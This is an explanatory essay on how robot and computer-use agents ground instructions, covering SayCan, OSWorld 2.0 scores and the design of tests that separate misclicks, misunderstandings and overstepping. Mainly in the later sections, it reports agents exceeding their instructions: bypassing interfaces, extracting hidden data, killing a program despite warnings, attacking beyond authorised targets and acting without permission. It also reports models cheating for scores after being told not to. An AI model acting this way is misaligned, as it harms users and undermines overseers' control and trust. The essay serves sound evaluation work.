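In an example with invented figures, a user says, "I spilled my tea, can you help?" The language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.4. No sponge is in view, so picking one up has only a 0.1 chance of success, while looking for one has a 0.9 chance. The scores are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the robot looks for a sponge. Once a sponge is in front of the robot, the chance of picking it up might rise to 0.9. That skill would then score 0.45, and the robot could choose it.

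Ahn and colleagues call the first factor "task-grounding" and the second "world-grounding". They tested versions of the system without each factor, but they call only the versions without the second "non-grounded", and the second is the only factor that depends on the state of the room. In the usual robotics sense, then, the grounding is the 0.9 and the 0.1, while the 0.4 and the 0.5 stand in for what the user wants.

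Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, with three people judging each result. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions, compared with 67% when they removed the value functions. In these figures, grounding cuts the share of wrong plans by about half, from 33% to 16%, although Ahn and colleagues say it "nearly doubles" performance. The benefit was largest for instructions that depend on the current state, such as "Put the coke on the counter" when the robot might already be holding the can. Correct plans for these instructions rose from 18% to 64%.

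About 65% of the remaining errors came from the language model, which stands in for the user's wishes, and 35% came from the value functions. On long tasks, the language model often stopped too early, for example after bringing one object instead of two. It also had trouble with requests such as "a snack that isn't an apple".

That factor is a rough substitute, because it measures how well a description follows the text of the instruction, and SayCan's language model receives no images of the room. Suppose a user asks for the white mug to go to the sink when there are two. Again with invented figures, the language model might give 0.3 to each of "pick up the left mug" and "pick up the right mug", because nothing in her words favours either. If the left mug, which has her tea in it, has its handle towards the robot, the chances of success might be 0.9 for the left and 0.8 for the right. The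 scores are then 0.27 and 0.24, so the robot takes her tea because that mug is easier to grasp, which doesn't indicate which mug she meant.

The formula also has no penalty for harm. It treats a skill as either advancing the instruction or contributing nothing, so pouring away the tea counts as no worse than gripping empty air. A designer could add a penalty for damage and a skill for asking the user, but someone would have to choose the numerical values for both.

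### When one model does both jobs

Later vision-language-action models, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, go straight from image and instruction to movement. Instead of two separate numbers, they have a single distribution:

p(a | image, instruction)

where a is the next movement. The model usually learns it from recordings of robots carrying out tasks.

This removes one of SayCan's weaknesses, which was that the scene affected the choice of skill only by making some skills more likely to succeed. The part of the system that interprets the request now has access to the image, so in principle it can use the tea in one mug to work out that the user probably means the other.

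A vision-language-action model is also harder to inspect than SayCan. If SayCan makes a bad choice, an engineer can see whether the error came from the language model or the value function. A vision-language-action model may give a movement a low probability because it wouldn't help the user, wouldn't work, or was rare in the training recordings, and an engineer can't tell which from the probability alone. Developers can restore part of SayCan's division by having another model write a plan first.

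The division was also useful for testing, because Ahn and colleagues could record separately whether the robot chose the right steps and whether it carried them out. In the mock kitchen, it chose the right steps for 84% of the instructions and carried them out for 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected the robot's choices but made its movements much less reliable. After the researchers added skills for opening and closing drawers, the robot planned correctly for all 21 requests involving a drawer but completed only a third of them. Someone who saw only the completion rate might have concluded that the robot didn't understand drawers.

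### Clicks and completed tasks

On screens, the equivalent comparison is between click accuracy and task completion. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) measured completion with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expenses claim by following a guide, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank records and accounting for a message that arrives while it works.

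Software checks the final state against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. The binary score is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score gives credit for checkpoints passed in unfinished tasks. The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 had 13.0% and 49.5%.

The finished tasks contribute 20.6 points to Opus 4.8's partial score. The other 34.2 points come from the 79.4% of tasks it didn't finish, where it earned about 43% of the credit on average. The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 about 42%. The two agents got about equally far on the tasks they failed, and Opus 4.8 was ahead because it finished more tasks.

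Newer models have much higher partial scores. Yutori, which has its own computer-use agent, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%, GPT-6 Astra at 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 70.6% on its *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026). These figures aren't strictly comparable. According to OpenAI, Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for the results in Fable 5.1's system card, and OpenAI's own figure for Astra comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 62.7% in Yutori's table and 65.7% on OpenAI's subset, so the choice of tasks and settings could account for a few points.

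Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page charts the binary score, while OpenAI gives the partial one. Astra could have earned its partial score of 72.6% by finishing almost none of the tasks or almost three quarters of them, which matters to someone who wants an expenses claim filed.

OpenAI's announcement also includes a safety test made of computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour. These are its figures for four models, where a dash means that it gives none:

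| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro | 92.7% | 76.9% | – | 87.3% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score on the offline subset | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% | – |
| Computer-use safety test (lower is better) | 2.4% | 22.0% | 11.5% | 18.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol missed 23.1% of clicks and Astra missed 7.3%, a drop of about two thirds. The share of credit they failed to earn on OSWorld 2.0 fell by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better clicking, but it suggests that missed clicks were not the main obstacle.

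Click accuracy is likely to be only loosely connected to task success, for two reasons. First, a missed click often does no harm, because the next screenshot shows that nothing happened and the agent can try again. If every miss ended the task, a model with 92.7% accuracy would make 20 clicks in a row only 22% of the time. Second, agents can avoid clicking. XLANG Lab and collaborators found that GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct calls to programs, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these methods and the visible interface.

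### Mislocating, misunderstanding and exceeding

An agent can fail by acting in the wrong place, by misunderstanding the request, or by doing more than the user allowed. XLANG Lab and collaborators instead sorted failures into lost or outdated information, bad timing, weak knowledge of specialised work, lack of checking, and forgetting over long tasks. Their examples still help distinguish the first three kinds of failure.

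The simplest kind of mislocation is a near miss. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) points out that *AppAgent*, a system that operates a phone, can identify the right button and still fail because its tap lands slightly to one side. In an OSWorld 2.0 booking task, an advertisement drifts across the screen while the agent decides how to close it. The agent locates the close button correctly in the screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. ScreenSpot-Pro would count that click as correct because its screenshots don't change.

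Misunderstanding often develops during a task. In one purchasing task, a new chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request, and the agent keeps following the old rule. XLANG Lab and collaborators call this "stale grounding", which is closer to a failure of communicative grounding than to a missed click. In another task, weaker agents submitted an incomplete application for an exchange visitor's form instead of asking a simulated user for the missing financial evidence.

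XLANG Lab and collaborators examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for cases where the agents exceeded their instructions. The agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden information from applications in about 14%. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice, an office program, and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

These percentages don't measure how often agents disobey, because whether an agent has exceeded its instructions depends on what the user permitted, including what she would reasonably expect it to leave alone. A user who wants a spreadsheet corrected may not care whether the agent clicks on the cells or edits the file with code, unless she has told it to use the program or the shortcut puts something at risk. Killing a program with unsaved documents is more serious because few users would agree to it.

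Some failures don't fit any of the three categories. An agent asked to upload a software project published a secret access key along with it, because the key was in one of the files. The agent put the project in the right place and did what the user said. It may not have noticed the key, which would make this a lack of competence rather than a bad motive.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scores an agent's steps as well as its result, to help find where a run goes wrong. The benchmark divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals, about nine per task, and language models judge whether the agent has met each one. This separates mistakes in clicking from actions unrelated to any subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld, which checks only the final state. The two scores count different things, but the gap suggests that agents sometimes reach an acceptable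 result without completing the expected steps.

An irrelevant action could come from a misunderstanding, a habit or a different aim. The clearest evidence of a different aim comes from tests that set a limit and check whether the agent respects it. In METR's 2025 tests, for example, models kept cheating for higher scores after being told not to.

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, but neither report describes a visual failure.

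Results for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, depend on the test. OpenAI gave models hard or impossible cybersecurity tasks without the safeguards that users normally get. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. Staying within the authorised target on one test therefore doesn't show that a model will respect limits elsewhere, even if it is very good at finding things on a screen.

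### What a test would need to record

A folder holds two drafts of a report, one from March and one from April. The user tells an agent, "Delete the old draft," meaning the one from March, and the agent deletes the one from April. A test that checks only whether the April draft is still there would give the same result for three quite different agents.

The first agent intended to delete the March draft but clicked one row too low. The second thought she meant the April draft, perhaps because she had edited the March one more recently. The third deleted the March draft as she asked, and then deleted the April one as well to free up disk space, although she had told it to leave everything else alone. To tell these agents apart, a test needs at least the following records:

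| Record | Mislocating | Misunderstanding | Exceeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the user meant | March | March | March |
| Draft the agent took her to mean | March | April | March |
| Draft the agent intended to act on | March | April | March, then April |
| Draft it clicked | April | April | March, then April |
| Did she allow it to delete the April draft? | No | No | No |

The last row is the same for all three, so we can't identify an agent that exceeds its instructions from a record of forbidden results alone. The test also has to show that the agent knew the limit. If the user never said to leave the April draft alone, the third agent might have thought clearing space was part of the job.

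The first row has to come from the user, or from a test designer who decides in advance what the user means. The second and third are the hardest to obtain. An evaluator can ask the agent to name its target before each click, but the answer may not match what produced the click. A vision-language-action model that produces movements without writing a plan may not give an answer at all. The test should also save the screen both when the agent decides and when it clicks. Otherwise, if the button moves between the two, the miss will look like a failure to locate it.

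An evaluator can check these records by running the task again with one thing changed. Making the rows larger should help only the first agent, and saying "I mean the March one" should help only the second. Blocking deletion of the April draft would protect the file, but the evaluator would also have to record failed attempts to see whether the agent was still trying to delete it.
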